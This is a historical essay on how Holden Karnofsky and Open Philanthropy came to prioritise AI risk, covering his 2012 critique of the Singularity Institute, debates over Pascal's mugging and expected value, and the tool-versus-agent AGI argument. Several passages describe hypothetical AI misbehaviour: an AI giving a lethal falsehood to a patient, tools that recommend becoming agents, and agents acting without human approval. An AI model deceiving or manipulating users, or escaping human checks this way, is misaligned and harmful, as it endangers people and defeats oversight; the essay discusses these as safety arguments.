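# How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy went from doubting AI risk to prioritising it

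## GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the two explanations of their change

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that grew out of the American charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2016 it made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence a major priority. Four years earlier Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had published a long argument against giving money to the main organisation then working on those risks. The reversal has two possible explanations. Karnofsky may have learned things about AI and the people who study it, or he may have come to care so much about future generations that even a remote danger from AI outweighed everything else.

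### The organisations and their founders

GiveWell began with eight friends in the finance industry who tried in their spare time to work out where to donate. They found little public information about whether charities' programmes worked, and the private foundations they approached refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and turned the search into a full-time project, according to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018).

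According to *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (Karnofsky, 2012), GiveWell wanted a convincing case that a charity's work was proven, cost-effective and scalable, meaning that empirical evidence showed the programme improved lives, that it did a lot of good per dollar, and that it could do more of the same with more money. Distributing insecticide-treated bed nets met this standard, but few other kinds of programme did. Those with strong evidence were mostly in global health and nutrition, and by mid-2012 GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. A charity that hopes to prevent a catastrophe nobody has yet seen cannot meet such a standard, however good its reasoning, because there is no record of averted catastrophes to measure.

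Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded one such charity, the Singularity Institute (SI), in 2000. He and his colleagues worried about what people now call the value alignment problem: how to make a very powerful AI system pursue what people actually want, when its builders may specify the wrong goal without noticing. In January 2013 SI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just taken over its conference. It kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society" (MIRI 2013).

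GiveWell began to loosen its standard in September 2011 through GiveWell Labs, for which it set aside about a quarter of its research time to study causes outside its usual scope. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) described the project as open to any giving opportunity in any sector. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance, and much larger sums seemed possible because GiveWell had just met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Tuna had been a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, through which they meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. By June 2012 the two organisations planned to work as a single team wherever their interests overlapped, though *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky,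 2012) added that each kept full authority over its own money.

"Open Philanthropy" here means the grantmaker at any date from 2014 on. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, but Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that this was so far only a brand, and that the people working under it still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. The project became a separate organisation in June 2017, after the decision on AI, and dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

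Open Philanthropy deliberately put major weight on the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers when it chose causes and grants, which is why one person's opinions matter so much to this history. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his move from sceptic to advocate a major factor in the organisation's taking on work on AI risk. He thought this was appropriate, and in a longer account he compared it with investment firms, where a change in the leaders' worldview can properly change the strategy.

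### Timeline, 2007 to 2016

- **2007.** Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell. In the same year Karnofsky first hears the case for worrying about AI, from people who will later belong to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible.
- **June 2010.** Readers have been asking about SI. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, Karnofsky grants that AI carries "enormous risks and upsides" but does not think SI a strong opportunity for donors.
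- **2011.** Tuna and Moskovitz found Good Ventures, and GiveWell launches GiveWell Labs.
- **2012.** Karnofsky (2012) publishes his critique of SI on Less Wrong, a website about rationality where many of SI's supporters write.
- **2013.** SI becomes MIRI. Karnofsky moves to San Francisco and meets more people who work on machine learning. GiveWell Labs starts exploring global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm large enough to set back humanity worldwide.
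- **January 2014.** Karnofsky and his colleagues begin a first, brief investigation of AI risk.
- **July 2014.** Karnofsky sets out his views on future generations in an essay on the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the same year.
- **Early 2015.** Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico help to convince Karnofsky that the value alignment problem is a real risk. Later that year Open Philanthropy co-funds a round of research grants on the subject.
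- **6 May 2016.** In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority for the year.
- **September 2016.** Karnofsky publishes his account of how and why he changed his mind.

### The two explanations

Karnofsky's own explanation is mostly about facts. He gave it at length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). He recalled that in 2012 he had assumed any topic this important would have a community of experts, and that if those experts did not endorse SI's worries, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. Over the next three years he met more people in the field, watched how it received Bostrom's book, and decided that the counterarguments did not exist. AI researchers had mostly not engaged with the question,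 and he came to think that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He also learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Both methods were attracting great excitement, and they made him think that future systems would be harder to understand from the inside than he had guessed, and that builders might find it easier to make a system that acts by itself than one that only gives advice. He had also grown less insistent on feedback loops, in which people try something, see the result and correct course. If this explanation is complete, Karnofsky's values need not have changed between 2012 and 2016.

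The rival explanation, that those values drove the change, is plausible. In July 2014, midway between the critique and the decision, Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, broadly accepted that most of the good a philanthropist does may fall to people not yet born. He added that this view made him more interested in global catastrophic risks, and that without it he would likely have favoured aid to the poor in developing countries. On this explanation, once the future counts for enough, preventing even a small chance of catastrophe from AI takes priority over providing any number of bed nets. It hardly matters whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, so what Karnofsky learned about machine learning would have had little effect on the 2016 decision.

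The argument behind this story is Bostrom's astronomical waste argument of 2003, which the people who told Karnofsky about AI risk had pointed him to. If humanity survives and spreads into space, the number of people who could one day live is enormous. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare, whenever they live, and multiplies each outcome's value by its probability must then give enormous weight to anything that affects whether that future comes about. Suppose, for illustration, that the future could hold 10 million billion lives (10¹⁶). Cutting the risk of losing it by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could hope to save directly. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2014 Karnofsky saw no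 obvious flaw in the reasoning but gave it only limited weight, because it relied on speculative predictions about a distant future. This is evidence against the crudest version of the moral explanation, though a person can care a great deal about future generations without accepting Bostrom's numbers.

Many people would now describe the second explanation by saying that Karnofsky became a longtermist. The word "longtermism", for the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily or most heavily in what we do now, dates from about 2017. Open Philanthropy made its decision in May 2016, so the word's absence from the documents of the time is no evidence that the idea was absent. The idea would appear there in phrases like "future generations", "the far future" and "astronomical waste".

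### Premises that are needed and premises that change

The two explanations differ on which kind of premise changed. An empirical premise is a claim about how the world is or will be, such as that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution might arrive within 20 years, or that computer scientists have good unpublished reasons not to worry. A moral premise is a claim about what matters and how much, such as that the welfare of people born in a thousand years counts as much as ours. Beliefs about experts and about the track record of speculative projects are also empirical, although they are not about AI. Some premises don't fit neatly into either category. One is how far to trust a rough guess at a probability, which comes up repeatedly in what Karnofsky wrote before 2012 and fits best with his beliefs about methods.

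Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the premises a decision needs from the premises that changed before it. Suppose a woman who has always loved her house buys a smoke alarm the day an electrician tells her the wiring is bad. Her decision depends on both her love of the house and the bad wiring, since she would not spend money to protect a house she did not care about. But only her belief about the wiring changed, and that explains why she bought the alarm this week.

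Concern for future generations could have played the same part in Karnofsky's decision as her love of the house. There is evidence that he at least had this concern early on. In August 2010, replying to readers' comments on his post about SI, he wrote that he "definitely" valued future generations, though he was not a strict utilitarian, and that a project able to cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. He added that someone confident that SI had, for example, a better than 0.01% chance of success would have reason to decide differently. By his own account, he lacked that confidence.

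This does not settle the matter, because a person can come to hold an existing moral view more strongly. Thinking that most of one's impact may lie with future generations, as he did in 2014, is a stronger commitment than valuing them, as he did in 2010. His view could have changed between the two statements, or the wording could differ only because the first was a quick reply to a commenter and the second was a considered essay.

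So three questions need asking of each document:

1. Which premises, empirical and moral, does Karnofsky state in it?
2. Which of them differ, in content or in strength, from what he had written before?
3. What does he say would have changed the conclusion?

His answers to the third question are often the most informative because they show which premise his decision depended on. In 2010 he named a probability, but in 2014 he named a moral view, without which he would probably have preferred to help the global poor. Both answers can be true if the decision needed both premises. They are also guesses about what he would have thought in circumstances that never arose, and people are not especially good at such guesses.

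### One man's account

Most of the evidence comes from Karnofsky himself, which is a problem, especially because his fullest explanation of the change is also the latest. He published it in September 2016, four months after announcing the new priority, when he had an interest in showing that the change was reasonable. In it he recalls events from up to nine years earlier. To his credit, he acknowledges its limits, writing "as I recall" about his first reactions and admitting that he is not entirely sure why he started to spend more time on SI in 2011.

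What Karnofsky wrote at the time is better evidence of his views then than his later recollections, and can sometimes be used to check them. In 2016 he recalled that even in the early years he had thought the general issue deserved more serious attention than it was getting. The 2010 blog post supports this, since in it he regretted that so many people laughed the subject off. But no document from 2007 to 2009 can be used in the same way to check his account of those first years. The earliest public records of his views that he could point to are from 2010, and he described them as vaguer than what he wrote in 2011.

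Karnofsky also did not speak for everyone whose agreement counted. In the 2012 critique, he wrote that GiveWell stood behind the refusal to recommend SI but that the specific arguments were his alone. In 2016 he described his views as fairly but not perfectly representative of those of colleagues working on AI. Tuna and Moskovitz had kept control of their own money under the 2012 arrangement, and they may have backed the new priority for reasons other than his.

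## Why GiveWell would not act on small chances of enormous benefits, 2007–2011

Karnofsky's 2010 post on SI had only three bullet points of substance, and he gave most of his reasons in the comments. That August a reader asked whether any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky accepted the point as stated, but he saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He wrote under GiveWell's post that he had discussed many such projects, and none had convinced him that it would improve humanity's odds of survival more than everyday good works, which add to the resources and skills people can draw on. It also bothered him that the arguments seemed to hold whatever the facts were, and would have sounded just as good in a different period or with different people running the project.

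### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also thought that giving to SI would mean falling for a "Pascal's mugging". Yudkowsky coined the term in 2007 for a puzzle about expected value. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people unless you give him five dollars. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can name any number he likes. If the number is large enough, the expected harm outweighs five dollars, however small the chance that he is telling the truth. The calculation therefore implies that you should pay him, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong.

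Karnofsky objected to acting simply because the stakes were so large, when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. A small chance of success did not by itself make something a mugging in his sense. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, an expected loss of one life, if he had high confidence in the figures.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who shared some of these worries, replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it exceeds some floor. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. He thought many existential risks similarly had odds clearly above some low threshold, such as one in a million. He also didn't think a tiny chance of making the difference was suspicious in itself. It would be odd, for example,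 to call a voter in an American swing state the victim of a mugging, even though that voter may have only a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election.

Karnofsky answered that he was not comfortable putting SI's chance of success above any threshold, however low. This is hard to defend as a claim about probability. But Beckstead had given a lower bound on the size of the danger, and a donor needs one on the chance that a particular charity will reduce it. Another reader had already asked what would follow if a charity trying to prevent the end of life caused it instead. If an effort is as likely to do harm as good, a lower bound on its chance of doing good does not show that it is worth funding.

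### The conversations with SI and Jaan Tallinn

In February 2011 Karnofsky put his doubts to Jasen Murray and other SI staff. According to Karnofsky's (2011) published notes of the interview, he told them he accepted many of their most controversial views. He agreed that AI without the right goals was an existential risk, and that AI with the right goals, if somebody could build it first, would be "astronomically beneficial". His doubts were about the team. Few prominent people better placed to judge its mission than he was had endorsed it, and he saw few patents, relevant publications or commercial products. He thought people with rare insights into intelligence should have been able to produce some of these along the way. The staff said they were working on publications and affiliations, but that releasing knowledge useful for building AI could work against their mission.

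Karnofsky said some people had told him he didn't need to believe in the team, because even an infinitesimal probability of success made the project worthwhile. He rejected this argument as a Pascal's mugging. SI's staff replied, "We agree with you on that," and said that SI did not use the argument, though others might use it on SI's behalf.

The staff had also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky spoke to him by phone in May, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) He compared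 his position to having a terminal disease, where trying something is better than doing nothing.

Karnofsky thought that developing safety tools so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei said that they might understand the bomb so poorly that the steps they thought would defuse it were the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not be able to help the bomb squad, and should work on other important problems.

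No part of Tallinn's case relied on a tiny probability. But his double-digit figure was for the danger, and Karnofsky and Amodei mainly doubted the remedy, so they could have accepted the figure and still declined to fund SI. In a summary that a Less Wrong user quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), Karnofsky attributed the disagreement mostly to philosophy, including how to quantify uncertainty and how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI. He thought computer science had less to do with it, though he had already suggested in their emails that an AI might only display options, as Google Maps does. He made that idea central to his critique the next year.

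### The Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky set out his general position that August in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The post mentioned charities working to prevent human extinction, but much of its argument came from a dispute about treating intestinal worms. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective charities, had started from a published estimate that deworming buys a year of healthy life for $3.40. He assumed that a deworming charity wasted a quarter of its money, which raised the figure to $4.60, still an excellent result. Karnofsky objected that the $3.40 was a rough estimate, and that a pessimistic assumption about waste did not correct it.

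GiveWell soon had reason to take this worry seriously, because it found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid. Karnofsky recalled this in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from the same year. He applied the principle to health charities as well, so it seems unlikely to have been an excuse for ignoring AI.

His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same idea in its rankings, treating every beer as if it began with ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review would then score about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews would score about 4.9.

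Charities have no review count, so Karnofsky asked Amodei to work out the mathematics using normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. One curve is the prior, which describes what you expected a donation to achieve before you saw the estimate. The other describes the estimate's likely error. The standard deviation measures how wide each curve is, and the variance is its square. If the prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the estimate is m₁ with an error of s₁, the best guess after combining them is:

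(m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Each figure counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, so doubling an estimate's error cuts its weight to a quarter.

Suppose you expect a donation to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a certain charity does 5 units, with an error of 1. Your prior and the estimate get equal weight, so you now expect 3 units from that charity. If the estimate were instead 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000, it would get only a millionth of the prior's weight, and your expectation would barely rise, to (1 + 0.001) ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001 units.

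Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. He set the prior at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and supposed that someone claims a value of X with an error that is also X, so that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The result is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. Once X is greater than 1, a bigger claim is worth less. Many people try to be cautious in a different way, by assuming a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is worthless. That only multiplies the claim by a fixed fraction, which a large enough claim can always overcome:

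| Claimed value (X) | After a 99.99% discount | After the Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky did not want donors to choose charities with this formula. He thought his gut sense of what actions usually achieve drew on more information than any prior he could write down. He trusted his informal objections more than the mathematics, and expected to keep them even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed. He said in the comments that he had no problem with maximising expected value as a goal, but objected to people calculating it from guesses and then taking the answer literally.

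### How much depends on the prior

The mathematics is sound, but much of the argument's strength comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution. About one draw in 30,000 falls more than four standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one in hundreds of billions falls more than seven above it. In the example above, 1,000 units is 999 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height as a fraction of its peak has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. Anyone who really held that prior would have ruled out the claim before hearing any evidence for it.

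Steven Kaas (2013) made this the main argument of *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a MIRI-funded reply on Less Wrong. He quoted Carl Shulman, who had worked at SI, on why real charities don't fit a normal curve. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries, a gap that would be almost impossible under a normal prior. Kaas also warned that if the person who made an estimate has already lowered it for seeming too good to be true, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason will end up with too low a figure.

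A log-normal prior, in which the order of magnitude follows the bell curve, is more realistic. If the median charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the average is about 14, because a few very good charities pull it up. An estimate of 1,000 that could be wrong by a factor of ten raises the expected value from 14 to about 120, and an estimate of a million with the same tenfold error raises it to nearly 4,000. But if the estimate of 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the expected value only rises to about 22. To make a huge claim worthless under this prior, the error has to span about as many orders of magnitude as the claim itself, whereas under the normal prior an error as big as the estimate was enough. Karnofsky later said that he had redone his analysis with log-normal distributions and that the picture hadn't changed much, which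 is plausible if he assumed errors that large.

Kaas's own example used a power law, which has still fatter tails. In that example, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second result is 100 times as large but starts out 1,000 times less likely, so evidence about ten times as strong is enough to make up the difference. Most of those million charities are also obviously not contenders, so the odds for a serious contender are better than one in a million.

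Karnofsky believed that most power laws would support his conclusions too. He thought the important question was whether the probability of having an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it doesn't, a mugger can always get the money by promising a larger benefit. Under Kaas's power law, the probability does fall faster, yet ordinary evidence can still establish a very large claim. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust an unsupported estimate, but it can't show that a whole class of charities is a bad bet.

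### What the two sides agreed on

Kaas tried to work out how sceptical a donor would have to be. He began with asteroids, where the evidence is good. Programmes costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of the kind that killed the dinosaurs, a risk of about one in a million per century. He roughly estimated that every $10,000 spent had saved, in expectation, one person alive today plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. Aid could save a life for about $1,000, so asteroid tracking matches aid only if the whole future matters at least ten times as much as everyone now alive.

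For AI, however, Anna Salamon of SI had estimated in a talk that research on the risk saved about eight present lives per dollar. If that is even roughly right, such research beats aid even without counting future generations. A donor who counted only present lives would have to give the estimate less than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being correct to prefer aid. Kaas guessed that the estimate was too high, though not by a factor of 10,000. But he did not show that it was well founded, which is what Karnofsky had been asking for since 2010.

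Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with Kaas's title and always had. The adjustment ruled out only charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own effectiveness. He also defended aid by appealing to the far future, because he thought Kaas's comparison left out the long-run effects of ordinary good works. Helping one person may lead that person to help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect. Beckstead made a similar point, and Kaas conceded that once you count such effects, the gap between aid and direct work on existential risk is no longer astronomical.

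In the same reply, Karnofsky rejected a popular solution to Pascal's mugging, capping how much any outcome can be worth. He thought one should pay $100 for a one-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, as long as the calculation is well supported. He therefore had no moral objection to long odds or very large numbers.

One reader still suspected that the disagreement was about values, since a donor may give no weight to people who don't yet exist. Kaas answered that, as far as he knew, Karnofsky had never endorsed discounting them. Another reader cited a transcript in which Karnofsky found it very questionable that creating a life is worth some reasonable fraction of saving one. Karnofsky may well have doubted how much future people matter, a question he took up at length in 2014, but he did not use those doubts in this argument. Neither he nor his critics claimed that future people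 don't matter.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to object to Karnofsky's remark that many readers found mugging-type arguments sufficient. "I'm against Pascal's Mugging. I invented that term", he wrote. He thought people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, because money should go first to the interventions that had at least a medium probability of working. He would not take up a long-term project whose chance of saving the world was as low as one in 2,000. Those odds are five times the 0.01% that Karnofsky had said in 2010 would be enough to change someone's conclusion about SI.

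Yudkowsky insisted on separating a project's chance of success from the difference one dollar makes to it. A single donation to a large effort, like a single vote, has a tiny chance of being decisive, and he saw nothing wrong with that. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) described the rejection of Pascal's mugging as the general view among people working on AI risk.

Both sides therefore wanted a sizeable probability, but they disagreed about whether anyone had shown one. Salamon's talk reached its figure by multiplying four guesses: an 80% chance that people would eventually build AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people would succeed in creating the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. The product is between 7% and 8%. Yudkowsky thought odds like that were an ordinary reason to act, similar to the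 odds on which people start internet companies. Another commenter replied that the 30% was indefensible, because a donor would have to be that confident of having picked the one organisation that would make the difference.

The 30% was also the step that Karnofsky had questioned in his interview with SI, when he asked for endorsements and achievements. These would have been evidence about the team, which a change in his view of future generations could not have provided. For the same reason, he could keep the principle and still argue in 2016 that AI no longer conflicted with it. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* he recalled that most of the SI supporters he met in the early years had conceded much of his criticism of the team and argued instead from the infinitesimal chance of an enormous benefit. For some time he took this to be his main disagreement with them, even though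 SI itself had consistently opposed the argument.

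## Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

In February 2011 Karnofsky told SI's staff that his intuitions about their work did not matter much because he knew so little about AI, but fifteen months later he thought they did. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained that he had since talked at length with SI's supporters and with sceptics who knew the subject, and no longer believed that anyone could dismiss his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become SI's executive director in November 2011, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered by SI in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in SI's favour.

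### The argument he was answering

Karnofsky gave his own summary of what SI believed:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AGI, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to get the highest score it can.
3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world for this purpose, and people will not be able to stop it.
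4. Its utility function therefore has to fit reasonably well with what humans want. SI called such an AI "Friendly". An "Unfriendly" one would essentially wipe out humanity.
5. Unless its builders take great care it will be Unfriendly, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible.
6. Somebody therefore needs to develop a theory of Friendliness before the first powerful AGI exists, and either use it or give it to whoever builds the AGI.

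Karnofsky did not claim to have a tight rebuttal, because he thought the Singularity Institute's case was too vague for one. He hoped his objections would force the institute to say which answers it would defend.

### Why a Friendly AI might still be a disaster

Karnofsky imagined that SI had built an AGI and written a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and that a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument and found no mistake. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if SI then switched the AGI on.

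Karnofsky borrowed an analogy from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on Less Wrong. Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure, then discover that the proof is wrong or relies on a bad definition of "secure". They still make these mistakes after decades of practice, and the builders of an AGI would not have that long. Karnofsky thought the comparison was too optimistic. The programmers might fail to capture their values in the formal definition, or they might capture them perfectly and find that acting on them had terrible results. Or the values might be fine, but the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had changed its surroundings.

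SI itself said that a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. He thought switching on such a machine would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without running an experiment first.

This made Karnofsky more pessimistic than SI about the AI it hoped to build. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought an AI might work if programmers could prove that it would keep its goals while rewriting its own code, but was certain to fail if they had no proofs at all. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Yudkowsky thought human values were complicated, but not infinitely so. He would have been fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and faced no penalty for wrong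 guesses, but that penalty was what worried Karnofsky.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, agreed that the problem was very hard and said that SI had spent much of its time telling people so. He thought the objection had little force unless there was a safer alternative. This seems right, since a theory of Friendliness would be worth a great deal if it raised an autonomous AGI's chance of avoiding disaster from almost zero to 10%. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet.

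### Tools and agents

He did have one alternative to offer. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Users who dislike the route can change the settings and ask again. The program has no reason to trick them, Karnofsky argued, because it is not trying to bring anything about in the world. He called such a system a tool, and described how it differs from an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions:

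| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data D | Show the user A, its likely results and other good options |
| Agent | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data D | Carry out A |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to carry out A. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, spoke its answers aloud, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could run this way, so a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His tool would have no goals to restrain, unlike what SI called an oracle, an AI with its own goals that people lock in a box and question.

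If he was right, SI was making things worse by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools, which would be safer. A tool-AGI could help researchers so much with the problem of Friendliness that all earlier work on it would become irrelevant, and it would let them test a utility function before giving it to an agent. Karnofsky was also bothered that SI had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. The papers people recommended to him assumed it would, and one included having goals in its definition of AI.

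Karnofsky had developed the idea in his 2011 emails with Tallinn, which the two published. In them he sketched a short program that determines what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities that existing people and computers lacked. Tallinn said that the prediction function was the part that worried him. He also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by connecting a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what to do and then does it. His example was a master program that queries which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

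In his published emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky accepted that the conversion would probably be easy. He also agreed that the tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. But he doubted that SI's research would help, since a greedy or malicious user would ignore it. As for everyone else, he thought hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

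The 2012 critique answered three other objections to tools. One was that an AGI would have to improve itself and so become an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. He said a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting some and explain why. He accepted that people racing for power might choose agents, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop them, since anyone reckless enough to launch an untested agent would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness.

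### The replies on tool AI

Yudkowsky thought tool AI sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. A powerful AI cannot check every possible plan, so it needs a clever way of searching for good ones. It also has to choose what to tell the user, so it must predict how the user will react and needs a way to rate possible explanations. Yudkowsky gave a Less Wrong commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the AI answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The AI has predicted that this news will lead the patient to suicide, which will get rid of the disease at no cost. This answer does well if the programmers rate answers by accuracy. If they rate them by how good the outcome is for the user, the AI may do best by saying something false.

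Users also could not check many of the answers. If the AI offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm this except by trying the protein.

Yudkowsky also argued that Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without anyone's permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how much software only makes suggestions because that is the software they see. Yudkowsky did not think SI was negligent for not discussing tool AI, since many famous AI researchers and science fiction writers had thought about the dangers of AI without proposing it. Even if a tool were the best design, he argued, someone would have to work out whether it was safe, which would take much the same skills as SI was trying to assemble.

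The two men then argued in the comments about AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested that a practical approximation of AIXI could report its predictions instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using a vast mixture of programs, and that nothing inside those programs has to match anything a person would recognise. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not think like a person either, yet its makers built a display that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a useful comparison. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose predictions he thought would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good ways of explaining them, and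 asked for real cases in which building a tool had failed.

Yudkowsky showed that a tool could be dangerous, which Karnofsky had already granted, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Karnofsky's case depended on people being able to understand what the software was doing, and the rise of deep learning later made him less confident that they could.

### What became of the tool prediction

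Ben West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, treated Karnofsky's claim about the default picture as a fairly concrete forecast that people could check. By then, others had explained why it might fail. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post on Less Wrong, imagined someone asking a tool AI for the best plan using the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far better than anything else at carrying out the plan. The tool could therefore honestly recommend that its user turn it into an agent.

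In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made the fullest case that tools would lose out to agents. Gwern's first argument was economic: people would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions. Having humans approve each decision also limits how fast a system can work. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, better software can at most double the speed of the process. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

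Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a boundary somewhere along a line, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly a thousand random examples, but only about ten if it can choose which points to ask about, because it can halve the remaining range each time. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned by predicting human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

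The economic argument is the stronger objection to Karnofsky's prediction. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's essay happen inside the computation, such as selecting which part of an image to process in detail. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could do that and still leave every decision about the outside world to a person.

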